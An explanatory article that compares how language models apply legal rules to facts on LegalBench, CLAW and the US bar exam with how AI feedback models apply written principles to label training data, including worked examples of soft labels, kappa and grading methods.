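# How well language models apply legal rules to facts, and what that implies for AI feedback models

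## The steps of legal reasoning and the job of a feedback model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For several years, lawyers and computer scientists have tested how well these models apply the law. They give a model a legal rule and a fact pattern (a short account of events) and ask what follows. AI developers use language models for what looks like a similar task. They write sentences describing how an AI system should respond, such as "do not give misleading advice", and have a model compare new responses against them. The results become training data for an AI system. A model used this way is a *feedback model*, the sentences are *written principles*, and a set of them is called a constitution, a model spec or a policy.

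Testing whether a model can apply a statute to facts may help developers judge whether to trust it to apply "do not give misleading advice" to a response that nobody has seen before. Lawyers have unusually precise terms for the ways in which applying a text to a situation goes wrong. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that law and AI alignment are closely alike, because courts and AI developers both use language written in advance to try to control decisions about situations they cannot foresee. He also sees a difficulty in having one model supervise another, because people then have two models to get right and oversee one of them only through the other. His argument is theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect legal results to carry over to feedback models but doesn't measure how far they do.

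### IRAC, with one worked case

American lawyers often break the analysis of a case into four steps: Issue, Rule, Application and Conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a set of 162 tests of language models on legal tasks, explains the scheme with an invented company, BusinessMart.

Amy sues BusinessMart in a US federal court. Federal courts can hear some lawsuits because the two sides are citizens of different states. A corporation is a citizen of both the state that incorporated it and the state where it has its "principal place of business". BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas and has a factory in Florida. Its chief executive and board members work at its headquarters in California.

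*Issue spotting* means recognising which legal question the facts raise. Here the question has already been narrowed to where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. *Rule recall* means stating the correct rule from memory. A lawyer would remember that, in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court defined a corporation's principal place of business as the place where its high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities, which lower courts had called the "nerve center". *Rule application* means explaining how the facts meet or fail each condition of the rule. BusinessMart's chief executive and board members are high-level officers, and they control the company from California, where they sit and work. *Rule conclusion* is the outcome alone, which here is California.

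Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others are done correctly. In the Hertz litigation, the lower courts used a different test, which looked first at whether a company did substantially more business in one state than in any other. Hertz was run from New Jersey, but California had 273 of its 1,606 rental locations and about $811 million of its $4.37 billion in annual revenue, so the trial court declared Hertz a California company. A lawyer who remembered only the old test could apply it correctly to BusinessMart and might well answer Texas.

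Errors in applying a rule can be harder to notice. The Supreme Court also requires the headquarters to be the actual centre of direction and control, not just an office that hosts board meetings. The answer "California, because the headquarters is there" names the right state but doesn't check this condition. If the officers ran the company from Texas and went to the California office only for board meetings, the same reasoning would give the wrong state.

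For this reason Guha and colleagues score conclusion and application separately, on the same tasks. The conclusion score depends only on whether the outcome is correct. For application, the model has to explain its answer, and a person with legal training checks whether the explanation contains errors (in the rule, the facts, the outcome, the logic or the arithmetic) and whether it contains any analysis. In one task, the model must decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American law that covers sales of movable goods, governs a sale such as Alice selling her bike to Bob. A model can restate the facts and the rule, give the correct outcome and make no errors, yet get no credit for analysis because it never states the connecting inference that a bike is a "good".

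### Rules and standards

How much work it takes to apply a legal text depends on whether the text is a rule or a standard. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with speed limits. "65 miles per hour" is a rule, so the driver's speed alone settles the legal result. "No faster than is reasonable" is a standard, so someone has to look into the driving conditions and decide what speed was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, locates the difference in when the law gets its content. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule beforehand, but a standard gets its content only after people have acted, which leaves more of the work to whoever interprets and applies it.

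Korobkin treats rules and standards as ends of a spectrum. If courts very occasionally excuse a driver who speeds to get a sick friend to the hospital, the 65 mph limit is still a rule. If they excuse speeding often and unpredictably, the limit becomes harder to classify and may end up working as a standard. Precedent can move a standard toward a rule. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court finds that an unheated one fails. Once later courts rely on that decision instead of reconsidering the question, the standard contains a rule that unheated apartments are not habitable. Tests that list the relevant factors without giving them weights fall somewhere in the middle, but closer to standards.

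In Hertz, the U.S. Supreme Court deliberately moved along this spectrum. Appeals courts had each been weighing plants, payrolls, sales and offices in their own way, and the Court wanted a simpler, more predictable test. It accepted that a clearer test would sometimes produce odd results, and it expected hard cases to remain, such as a company whose officers work in several places and coordinate over the internet.

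"Do not give misleading advice" is a standard. No single fact makes advice misleading, and a response can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Guha and colleagues restricted their tasks to questions with objectively correct answers and left out those on which "reasonable minds may differ", so a good score on their tasks is only limited evidence of how well a model applies this standard.

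### How a feedback model produces a training label

Before 2022, developers usually trained chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compared pairs of responses and marked the better one. Developers trained a second model, the *preference model*, to predict those choices by scoring each response, and then trained the assistant by trial and error to produce responses that score highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with the output of a feedback model. Later training methods have built on this one, and Caputo describes this family of methods, which includes both human and AI feedback, as standard in all the leading models.

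In the preparatory stage of their procedure, a model answers a prompt that people wrote to provoke harmful output, criticises its own answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The team then trains a model on the rewritten answers. They noticed that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful anyway. The same pattern occurs in legal reasoning, when a model reaches a sound conclusion despite applying the rule badly.

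The newly trained model then writes two responses to the same prompt for labelling. The feedback model receives the conversation, one principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of the 182,831 comparisons. They found that this gave a more robust preference model than using the same principle throughout.

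An invented example shows the arithmetic. A customer asks whether she can return a laptop she has opened, and the shop's policy, quoted earlier in the conversation, allows returns within 30 days but deducts 15 percent for opened items. Response A: "Yes, you have 30 days." Response B: "Yes, you have 30 days, but the shop will keep 15 percent because you opened it." The principle asks for the response that is less misleading. Suppose the feedback model gives a probability of 0.18 to "(A)" as the next piece of text and 0.42 to "(B)", with the remaining 0.40 spread over everything else it might have produced. Only the two options matter, so the developers rescale them to add up to 1:

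$$\hat{p}(B \text{ better}) = \frac{0.42}{0.18 + 0.42} = 0.70$$

This 0.70 is a *soft label*, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines as an estimate of the true probability that one response is preferable to the other. A hard label would round both 0.70 and 0.51 to 1.

The preference model learns from these numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption for paired comparisons, the probability that B beats A depends only on the gap between their scores:

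$$p(B \text{ better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

A target of 0.70 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85, but no finite gap corresponds to a target of 1, so hard labels keep pushing the two scores apart, even for close calls. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspected this was because the feedback model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a response a 70 percent chance of being better, that response is better about 70 percent of the time.

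They also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning typically ended with an explicit choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant then gave more extreme responses. To counter this, they clamped the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, so a 0.98 entered the training data as 0.60.

Whether or not the feedback model writes out its reasoning, the preference model receives only a label, which is a number attached to a pair of responses. In legal terms, the label is a rule conclusion. It would be the same whether the feedback model preferred response B because B is longer or because it detected the missing 15 percent, so the preference model could not distinguish the two cases.

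The principles were mostly loose standards. Under one, the feedback model had to pick the response more likely to come from a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person", which is similar to the "reasonable person" in negligence law that Korobkin cites as nearly a pure standard. Another required it to pick the less harmful response but avoid ones that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", which amounts to a factor test without weights. The feedback model saw a few prewritten example comparisons in its prompt but had no record of its own earlier labels. Unlike in the unheated apartment example, one decision therefore did not settle the next.

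### Matching the two jobs

The table below matches the four legal steps to the feedback model's work, with the laptop example in the right-hand column. The table does not show whether the match is close enough to support predictions.

| Legal step | BusinessMart | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue spotting | Which question do the facts raise? | Notice what in the two responses the principle bears on: A omits the 15 percent deduction |
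| Rule recall | State the nerve-center rule from memory | Largely drops out, because the principle is in the prompt |
| Rule application | The officers direct the company from California | A customer relying on A would expect a full refund, so A misleads her |
| Rule conclusion | California | B, at 0.70 |

Some legal tests also leave out the recall step. Guha and colleagues put the relevant rule in the prompt when they test conclusions, so those tasks, and the matching application tasks, are the nearest legal equivalent to what a feedback model does. But a feedback model sometimes still needs recall. One of the 2022 principles concerned whether a response "encourages illegal, unethical or immoral activity", and a model cannot apply that without knowing what is illegal. Likewise, if the shop's policy had not been in the conversation, the feedback model would have needed to know about the deduction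 from somewhere else.

Issue spotting changes more in a feedback model's job. A lawyer looks at the facts and works out which law is relevant. When principles are drawn at random, the feedback model may get a principle about age-appropriate language and two responses about laptop returns, and it still has to produce a probability.

### Two measures that discount guessing

Plain accuracy can mislead on both kinds of test when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 responses comply with a policy and 10 violate it. A grader model (any language model that scores an answer) that marks everything as compliant is right 90 percent of the time but catches no violations. *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracy on each class, so this grader gets 100 percent on the compliant responses, 0 percent on the violations, and 50 percent overall. A grader that correctly passes 72 of the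 90 compliant responses and catches 8 of the 10 violations has a lower plain accuracy, 80 percent, but its balanced accuracy is also 80 percent, and it is more useful. Guha and colleagues adopted balanced accuracy because some of their tasks have very uneven classes, and one small model did give the same answer to every question on nine of their issue-spotting tasks.

Balanced accuracy needs an answer key. For standards there often isn't one, and researchers then ask how far a model agrees with human experts, or the experts with each other. Raw agreement flatters everyone when one answer is common, so they report *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

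$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two graders each mark 90 of 100 responses as compliant and 10 as violations. If they assigned those marks at random, they would agree on 82 percent of the responses (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Agreement on 96 percent would give a kappa of about 0.78. There is some dispute over how high kappa must be to count as good.

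Kappa measures only agreement, so two grader models that make the same error every time a given case comes up can reach a kappa of 1 even though both are wrong.

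## Benchmarks that score each step of legal reasoning separately

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers for comparing models. A lawyer can't tell from a single score whether a model forgot the rule or misapplied it. Guha and colleagues objected that earlier legal benchmarks treated every task involving legal text as "legal reasoning". They sorted the tasks in LegalBench by the kind of reasoning each one needs and scored each kind separately.

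### What the 162 tasks test

The LegalBench team published a call for tasks in August 2022. Law professors, practising lawyers and researchers who study law with computers sent in proposals, and the organisers checked them for legal correctness. The paper's 40 authors include these contributors. The tasks draw on 36 datasets. Some were already public, and the team split them into short questions. Legal scholars had compiled others by hand for their own research and never released them. Contributors wrote the rest for LegalBench.

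| Category | Tasks | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Issue spotting | 17 | Does this post on a legal advice forum concern public benefits? |
| Rule recall | 5 | What are the four requirements for a class action in US federal court? |
| Rule application and rule conclusion | 12, used for both | Under the rule given here, does the Uniform Commercial Code govern this sale, and why? |
| Interpretation | 118 | Does this contract clause give one party the right to audit the other? |
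| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? |

Interpretation means working out what a legal text provides, and rhetorical understanding means recognising the role a passage plays in a legal argument. Neither fits neatly into IRAC, yet interpretation accounts for 73 percent of the benchmark. Thirty-eight of its tasks ask whether a contract clause is of a certain type, and another 34 are multiple-choice questions about merger agreements. Guha and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how common such documents are and how much money depends on them.

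Only 12 tasks ask a model to apply a rule to facts, and six of those use diversity jurisdiction, the rule that lets Amy sue BusinessMart in federal court. The rule also requires the amount in dispute to exceed $75,000. In the easiest version, one plaintiff brings one claim against one defendant. The hardest has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant, so the model has to add up the amounts as well as compare the states. The other six tasks cover hearsay, the distinctiveness of trademarks, a court's power over an out-of-state defendant, the debts a company takes on when it buys another's assets, deceptive telemarketing, and the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC).

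The issue-spotting tasks are also narrower than their name suggests. Sixteen of the 17 use posts from one legal advice forum, and each asks whether a post touches on one named area of law. The model only has to answer yes or no, whereas a lawyer with a new client has to find the issues unprompted. Answering these yes-or-no questions is fairly close to what a feedback model does when it gets a principle drawn at random.

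### How application was graded

For each of the 12 shared tasks, models give only an outcome under one prompt and an explanation under another that also asks for reasoning. One person grades the explanations using an answer guide that lists the inferences each fact pattern requires and the mistakes models commonly make.

The grader marks each explanation for *correctness*, meaning it contains no errors, and for *analysis*. In the example of Alice's bike, an explanation that never identifies the bike as a good can pass on correctness but not on analysis. An explanation that applied the common law to the sale would fail on correctness because the common law governs contracts for services and real estate, so the explanation misstates the rule and gets the outcome wrong.

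An explanation fails on correctness if it contains a single error in the rule, facts, outcome, logic or arithmetic. The grader also counts invented facts and wrong intermediate steps as errors. For example, if a model said that the UCC governed the sale because Alice ran a bike shop, the explanation would fail even though the outcome was right, because the facts don't mention a shop.

An explanation that fails on correctness automatically fails on analysis, so a model's analysis score can't be higher than its correctness score. Dividing the analysis score by the correctness score gives roughly the share of the model's error-free explanations that contained the necessary inference.

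### The 2023 scores

Guha and colleagues tested 20 models in 2023 but graded explanations from only three, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1, because smaller models could seldom write a usable explanation. All three are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The figures are percentages, averaged over the tasks in each category.

| Model | Issue spotting | Rule recall | Rule conclusion | Application: correctness | Application: analysis |
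|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 59.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude-1 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 score nearly the same on conclusions and differ by only 3 points on correctness, but almost 15 points separate them on analysis. Dividing analysis by correctness gives about 97 percent for GPT-4, 96 percent for Claude-1 and 76 percent for GPT-3.5. So about a quarter of GPT-3.5's error-free explanations left out the step from the facts to the outcome. A benchmark that scored only conclusions would not have shown this difference between the two weaker models.

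GPT-3.5 scored 78.0 on conclusions and 58.5 on correctness. If both scores were simple percentages from the same set of answers, the 19.5-point gap would be the share of answers that reached the right outcome with a faulty explanation. This is because a wrong outcome is one of the five errors, so every explanation that passed would have the right outcome.

The two scores come from different answers, though. GPT-3.5 gave its conclusions in one run and its explanations in another, under a different prompt, and a model may reach a different conclusion when it has to explain itself. The explanations were also limited to 150 tokens (word fragments), roughly 110 words, on every task except the hardest diversity one.

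The metrics also differ. Correctness is a plain percentage, while most of the conclusion scores use balanced accuracy. The task on inherited debts uses F1, which gives partial credit when a model finds some of the applicable exceptions. On a task with uneven classes, the choice of metric alone could hide or create a gap between conclusion and explanation scores.

Finally, the person grading the diversity tasks read only 30 of the roughly 300 explanations for each task. If a model's true rate on a task were 80 percent, a sample of 30 could easily give anything from 66 to 94 percent. Averaging over 12 tasks removes much of this noise, but not all.

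The gap is 19.5 points for GPT-3.5, 18.1 for Claude-1 and 7.7 for GPT-4. Measurement quirks probably don't explain all of the first two gaps, and the paper includes at least one explanation that gives a false reason for a right outcome. But these averages don't show how often that happens. Measuring it would require grading both the outcome and the explanation in the same answer.

### Averages within a task

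Some tasks sort their fact patterns into groups that test different parts of a rule. One tests hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as evidence that what it asserts is true. American courts generally exclude hearsay. GPT-4 was right on 97 percent of the 29 ordinary examples of hearsay, but on only 45 percent of the 20 cases in which a party offered the statement for some other purpose. In an invented example of the second type, to show that a driver had been warned, a witness testifies that a passer-by shouted "the bridge is out". The shout isn't hearsay because it doesn't matter whether the bridge really was out.

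GPT-4 got about 83 percent of the whole hearsay task right, but that score alone doesn't show that it did worse than a coin flip on one of the rule's two conditions. A model that checked whether someone spoke outside court but mostly ignored why a party was offering the statement would produce this pattern. Guha and colleagues caution that the groups of examples are too small for statistical analysis, and there may be other explanations. Many written principles also have two conditions. A feedback model might apply the first half of "less harmful, but not preachy" and ignore the second, and its average score would still look fine as long as few responses were preachy.

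The trademark task shows a different weakness. American courts place product names on a scale of five categories, from generic ("Salt" for salt) to fanciful (an invented word). GPT-4 correctly classified every name at the two ends of the scale, but 72 percent of the descriptive names and 70 percent of the suggestive ones, which fall in between. "Sharp" for a television is descriptive because it describes a quality of the picture, while "Greyhound" for a bus company is suggestive because it only hints at speed. Telling the two categories apart requires judging how much imagination a customer needs to connect the name with the product. This part of the test works more like a standard than a rule, even though every question has an official answer.

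Results on two tasks about the US tax code suggest that the format of the question also matters. Guha and colleagues class them as interpretation, but both tasks require a model to apply statutes to a taxpayer's facts. GPT-4 scored 86.8 when the question was yes or no, and 8.3 when it had to calculate the tax owed, with answers within 10 percent of the true amount counted as correct. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns 50 percent on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a calculation. The calculation prompts were also much longer, averaging over 12,000 words compared with about 150 for the yes-or-no prompts. The results are a reason not to treat high scores on yes-or-no questions as evidence that a model can work through a statute.

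### The leaderboard in 2026

The evaluation company Vals AI ranks 149 models in *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. The tenth model was 1.7 points behind the first, and the fiftieth was 5 points behind. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the 2023 leader, scored 80.46, and GPT-3.5 scored 64.37. The best model makes about 40 percent fewer errors than GPT-4 Turbo.

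Vals AI itself describes the benchmark as largely saturated, meaning the overall score barely separates the best models any more. Newer models sometimes score lower than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.57, below Opus 4.7 at 85.25, and Grok 4.7 scored almost 2 points below Grok 4.6.

Writing out reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help. Vals AI tested several models with and without this "thinking" mode. It raised accuracy by 10 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 2.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with it (82.06) than without it (82.95). These accuracy figures don't show whether the written reasoning was sound.

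Vals AI puts the best models at about 92 percent on issue spotting and on conclusions, and at no more than 84 percent on rhetorical understanding. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 82.9 on issue spotting and 89.9 on conclusions. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, since Vals AI ran its own tests and may have prompted and averaged differently. If they are, models have improved by about 9 points on issue spotting and only about 2 on conclusions.

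Rule application is the most relevant category for a feedback model, but the leaderboard gives the least information about it. Vals AI lists application among the six categories, but its written findings don't give a score for it or describe how to grade it. Vals AI also defines the category differently, asking the model to analyse how a rule was applied to reach a conclusion, whereas in the original tasks the model applies the rule itself.

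One obstacle is the amount of human grading required. Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts the benchmark's website, provides code for scoring most tasks automatically, but for rule application it provides only a gradebook for human graders. In 2023, graders had to read about 600 explanations per model, which would come to about 90,000 for 149 models. Vals AI marks free-text answers to at least one recall task, so it could probably have a model do the grading, but the scores would then depend on how well that model recognised faulty explanations.

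So the 88.56 percent is evidence that current models usually choose the right answer to short legal questions, but not that they correctly explain how the rule leads to that answer.

### Reciting a rule and using it

The 2023 scores already suggested that recall and application are separate abilities. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on recall and 89.9 on conclusions when the prompt supplied the rule. Claude-1 beat GPT-4 on three of the five recall tasks, even though it was 10 points behind on conclusions. However, the recall tasks test different law from the conclusion tasks. One covers citizenship requirements around the world, for example, and another covers the ethical rules for New York judges. The scores may differ partly because some of this law is obscure.

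Guha and colleagues also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem by keeping the fact patterns the same. They gave GPT-3.5 some of the conclusion tasks with two prompts. One only named the rule, as in "determine if the following fact patterns give rise to diversity jurisdiction", and the other also stated the rule's conditions. If the model's only difficulty were remembering the rule, stating the conditions should have helped on every task.

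Including the rule in the prompt helped considerably on the trademark task, the UCC task and two of the diversity tasks. On the other tasks, it made little difference or even lowered the score. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 may already have known some of the rules from its training data, and that some fact patterns were too hard for it even with the rule in the prompt. Only the second explanation concerns applying the rule, and it is the more worrying one for a feedback model, whose prompt already contains its principle.

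The wording of the instructions also affected scores. On four of five tasks, GPT-3.5 did better with a plain-language description than with the technical text that lawyers had used to label the data, by as much as 21 points. On the fifth task, which concerned keeping confidential information after an agreement ends, it did substantially worse with the plain version. Changing the worked examples in the prompt also changed scores, by more than 20 points for one small model on one task. Each score in the table above therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Guha and colleagues call their results a lower bound because better prompts might raise them.

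*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates reciting the law from using it more clearly, testing ten models on China's national statutes and on real cases. Chinese courts decide mainly from written statutes, and a judgment cites the exact article, paragraph and subparagraph it relies on. The benchmark therefore covers all 306 national statutes in every available version, divided into 64,849 entries. In one recall test, a model received the text of a provision and had to say where in the statute it appeared. In the other, it received the location and had to recite the text.

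The models did badly at naming where a provision appears in the law. Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did best but named the right article only 58.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.1 percent, DeepSeek-R1 55.8 and Qwen-2.5-Max 24.1. All six models from outside China scored lower still. Average accuracy fell to about a third of the article-level figure if models also had to name the right paragraph. When they recited provisions, they sometimes invented text or quoted a version of the law no longer in force.

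For the case test, the researchers used 254 "guiding cases", which China's Supreme People's Court publishes as examples for other courts. Each model received the facts and the central question in dispute and had to give a reasoned answer. A grader model compared the answer with the court's reasoning and gave an overall mark out of 100, along with marks out of 20 for qualities such as the rigour of the reasoning and the accuracy of the legal knowledge. To show accurate legal knowledge, a model had to work out from the facts which articles applied.

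| Model | Right article named (%) | Case reasoning (out of 100) | Knowledge in the case test (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 58.8 | 71.52 | 14.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.1 | 80.11 | 17.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8 | 83.30 | 18.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 24.1 | 76.83 | 16.46 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | below 24.1 | 84.77 | 18.48 |

Doubao ranked first of the ten models at recall but seventh at case reasoning. It could identify which article a passage came from but often failed to find the article that governed a dispute. Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked no higher than fifth at naming articles but first at case reasoning, and it also got the highest knowledge score.

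Xu and colleagues conclude that legal knowledge is necessary for good legal reasoning but not sufficient. Doubao's results support the claim that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is harder to defend, because the best reasoner named the right article less than a quarter of the time. But recall of article numbers may be a poor measure of legal knowledge, since a lawyer can know what a provision requires without remembering whether it is article 12 or article 13.

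The researchers point to a correlation between recall and case reasoning across the ten models, of 0.61 for articles and 0.70 for paragraphs. These figures are very imprecise with so few models. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.61 runs from about zero to 0.9. A general improvement in model quality would also raise both scores, even if neither skill depended on the other.

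The grading is another source of doubt, because the two graders, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were also the two highest scorers. Self-preference can't fully explain the ranking, since both graders produced the same order, with DeepSeek-R1 placing Gemini above itself. But their agreement doesn't show that either was right. On a subset of 20 cases, the automated marks had a correlation of 0.82 with those of legal experts, while the experts' marks had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. Grading error probably doesn't account for a drop as large as Doubao's, from first to seventh, but it could easily change the exact gaps between neighbouring models.

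Doubao's weakness would matter more for some feedback models than others. In the 2022 procedure of Bai and colleagues, the program supplied one principle at a time, so the feedback model didn't have to find the relevant one. If a developer instead puts a policy of several thousand words in the prompt and asks whether a response complies, the feedback model first has to work out which clause the response might break, and it could fail at this even if it can quote every clause perfectly.

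### What the design leaves out

LegalBench never asks a model to carry one case through all four steps. A forum post about welfare benefits tests issue spotting and nothing else. On a law exam, by contrast, a student who misses the issue has no use for the right rule. A rough calculation shows how quickly errors could build up. Multiplying GPT-4's 2023 scores for issue spotting, recall and correct application gives

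$$0.829 \times 0.592 \times 0.822 \approx 0.40$$

A feedback model with its principle in the prompt can skip the recall step, and the product of the remaining scores is about 0.68. Neither number is a forecast, because the scores come from tasks on different areas of law and multiplying them assumes that errors at each step are independent. Errors probably cluster on the hard cases, which would make the true figures higher. But a model with decent scores on every step can still fail a large share of complete analyses.

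The fact patterns are also very short. On the application tasks, their average length ranges from 7 words for the trademark names to 72 for the sales of company assets, and they contain little that isn't relevant. A feedback model reads a conversation and two full responses, and most of that text may have nothing to do with the principle. LegalBench doesn't measure how well a model finds the relevant sentence in a page of irrelevant ones.

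Its coverage of the law is narrow too. Contracts and corporate law have 58 tasks each, while civil procedure has 8 and evidence has 1. Most of the law is American, and all the questions are in English. For feedback models, these gaps probably matter less than the restriction to questions with one agreed answer.

The last problem is that models may have seen the questions during training. Nine of the 12 application tasks were online before the benchmark came out, and only the tasks on inherited debts, telemarketing and the UCC were new. For the tasks on predicting citations, the team used court opinions published after 1 January 2023, which most models of the time could not have seen but newer models could have. The questions, their answers and the guides for grading explanations have been public since 2023. A model trained in 2026 could have learned from any of them, so some unknown part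 of the 88.56 percent may come from memorization.

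## Bar examinations and law school examinations

Unlike LegalBench, essay questions on bar and law school exams require a candidate to work through one case from the facts to the outcome. Many people take the same exams, so researchers can compare models with human candidates. But the best-known results come from multiple-choice questions, where examiners see only which answer a candidate picked.

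### The parts of the US bar exam

Nearly every US state requires people to pass a bar exam before they can practise law, and most states have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE). *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) describes its three parts. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) has 200 multiple-choice questions and lasts six hours. The Multistate Essay Examination has six essays and lasts three hours. The Multistate Performance Test, also three hours, has two longer writing tasks and includes the legal materials needed for them. The MBE counts for half of the 400 points, and the two written parts make up the rest. Most states that use the UBE set the pass mark at 270.

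The performance test is the part of the bar exam most like a feedback model's job, because the candidate doesn't have to remember the law. Martínez's figures combine it with the essays, so they don't show how well a model did on the test alone.

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) describes the MBE as a test of 200 questions. It has 25 in each of seven subjects: torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), contracts, evidence, real property, civil procedure, constitutional law, and criminal law and procedure. The examiners use the remaining 25 to experiment with the design of the test. Most questions describe a fictional situation in which some details matter and others are there only to distract.

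In one published sample question, a train has hit a car at a crossing, and the parties disagree about whether the train sounded its whistle. A neighbour who wasn't there that day offers to testify that the train always sounds it. The candidate has to decide whether the court should admit her testimony. Two of the options are yes and two are no, each with a different reason. The candidate therefore has to recognise the right reason as well as the right outcome, but doesn't have to write the reason.

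### Reaching the right answer by elimination

This invented question shows how much of the reasoning a candidate can skip. On Monday, a homeowner offers a painter $3,000 to paint her house and promises to keep the offer open until Friday. On Wednesday, the homeowner's brother truthfully tells the painter that she has hired someone else. On Thursday, the painter phones the homeowner and accepts. Do they have a contract?

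- (A) No, because a contract to paint a house must be in writing.
- (B) No, because the painter already knew that she had hired someone else.
- (C) Yes, because she promised to keep the offer open until Friday.
- (D) Yes, because only the homeowner herself could withdraw the offer.

The answer is (B). Painting is a service, so the common law governs the contract. Under that law, a promise to keep an offer open generally doesn't bind the person who made it unless she got something in return, and the painter gave her nothing. An offer ends when the person who received it learns from a reliable source that the person who made it has done something clearly inconsistent with it. The brother's news therefore ended the offer on Wednesday, and the painter accepted too late.

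A candidate can reach (B) without knowing the rule about reliable news. She may remember that a small service contract doesn't have to be in writing, which rules out (A), and that a bare promise to keep an offer open isn't binding, which rules out (C). She then has an even chance of guessing (B).

Another candidate may wrongly think that an offer lapses as soon as the homeowner hires someone else, whether or not the painter knows. He also picks (B), so he gets the same mark as a candidate who knows the law. If the brother had kept quiet, the painter would have accepted in time and the homeowner would have had contracts with two painters, but this candidate would still have answered no.

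Elimination can account for a large part of a score. Suppose a candidate properly solves a share $s$ of the questions, narrows each of the others to two options, and guesses. Her expected score is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Under this assumption, she can score 76 percent, roughly GPT-4's score in 2023, by solving only 52 percent of the questions.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on a practice Multistate Bar Examination bought from the examiners. They ran 107 sample exams with different prompts and settings. GPT-3.5 did best when asked to rank its top three choices, getting 50.3 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing and an average of 68 percent for human candidates. It reached a passing level in evidence (63 percent) and torts (62 percent) but got only 35 percent in criminal law, where humans averaged 71 percent.

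GPT-3.5 ranked the right answer among its top two choices 71 percent of the time and among its top three 88 percent. Bommarito and Katz took this as a sign that the model was good at rejecting wrong options, and that confusing wording might explain some of its errors. But most of this success came from its first choices. If it had picked its second and third choices at random, the right answer would still have been in its top two about 67 percent of the time and in its top three about 83 percent, only 4 or 5 points lower.

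They predicted that a language model might pass the MBE within 18 months. It took about ten weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10 percent of test-takers. Katz, Bommarito and two colleagues had run the simulation. GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the MBE questions correctly, which converts to 158 of 200 points, and got 140 of 200 for the written parts, a total of 298. (The lawyers' magazine *ABA Journal* gave 297 in its report, ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.)

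### Martínez's re-evaluation

Martínez accepted GPT-4's UBE score of 298 for the sake of argument and examined its percentile. The examiners don't publish percentiles for the UBE, and OpenAI gave no source for its 90th percentile figure. He traced the figure to a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had used a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". The Illinois chart for February 2019 is consistent with the figure, since it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

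February is an unusual month to use for comparison because most people who take the Illinois bar exam that month have already failed it in July. They score much lower, with a median of about 264 in February compared with about 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | MBE | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
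| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers, estimated | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed, estimated | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the bottom two rows, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve. He used 143.8, the average MBE score that the examiners publish for first-time candidates, as the average for both the MBE and the essays, because the examiners scale essay scores to match the MBE. He worked out the spread of total scores from New York's pass mark and pass rate.

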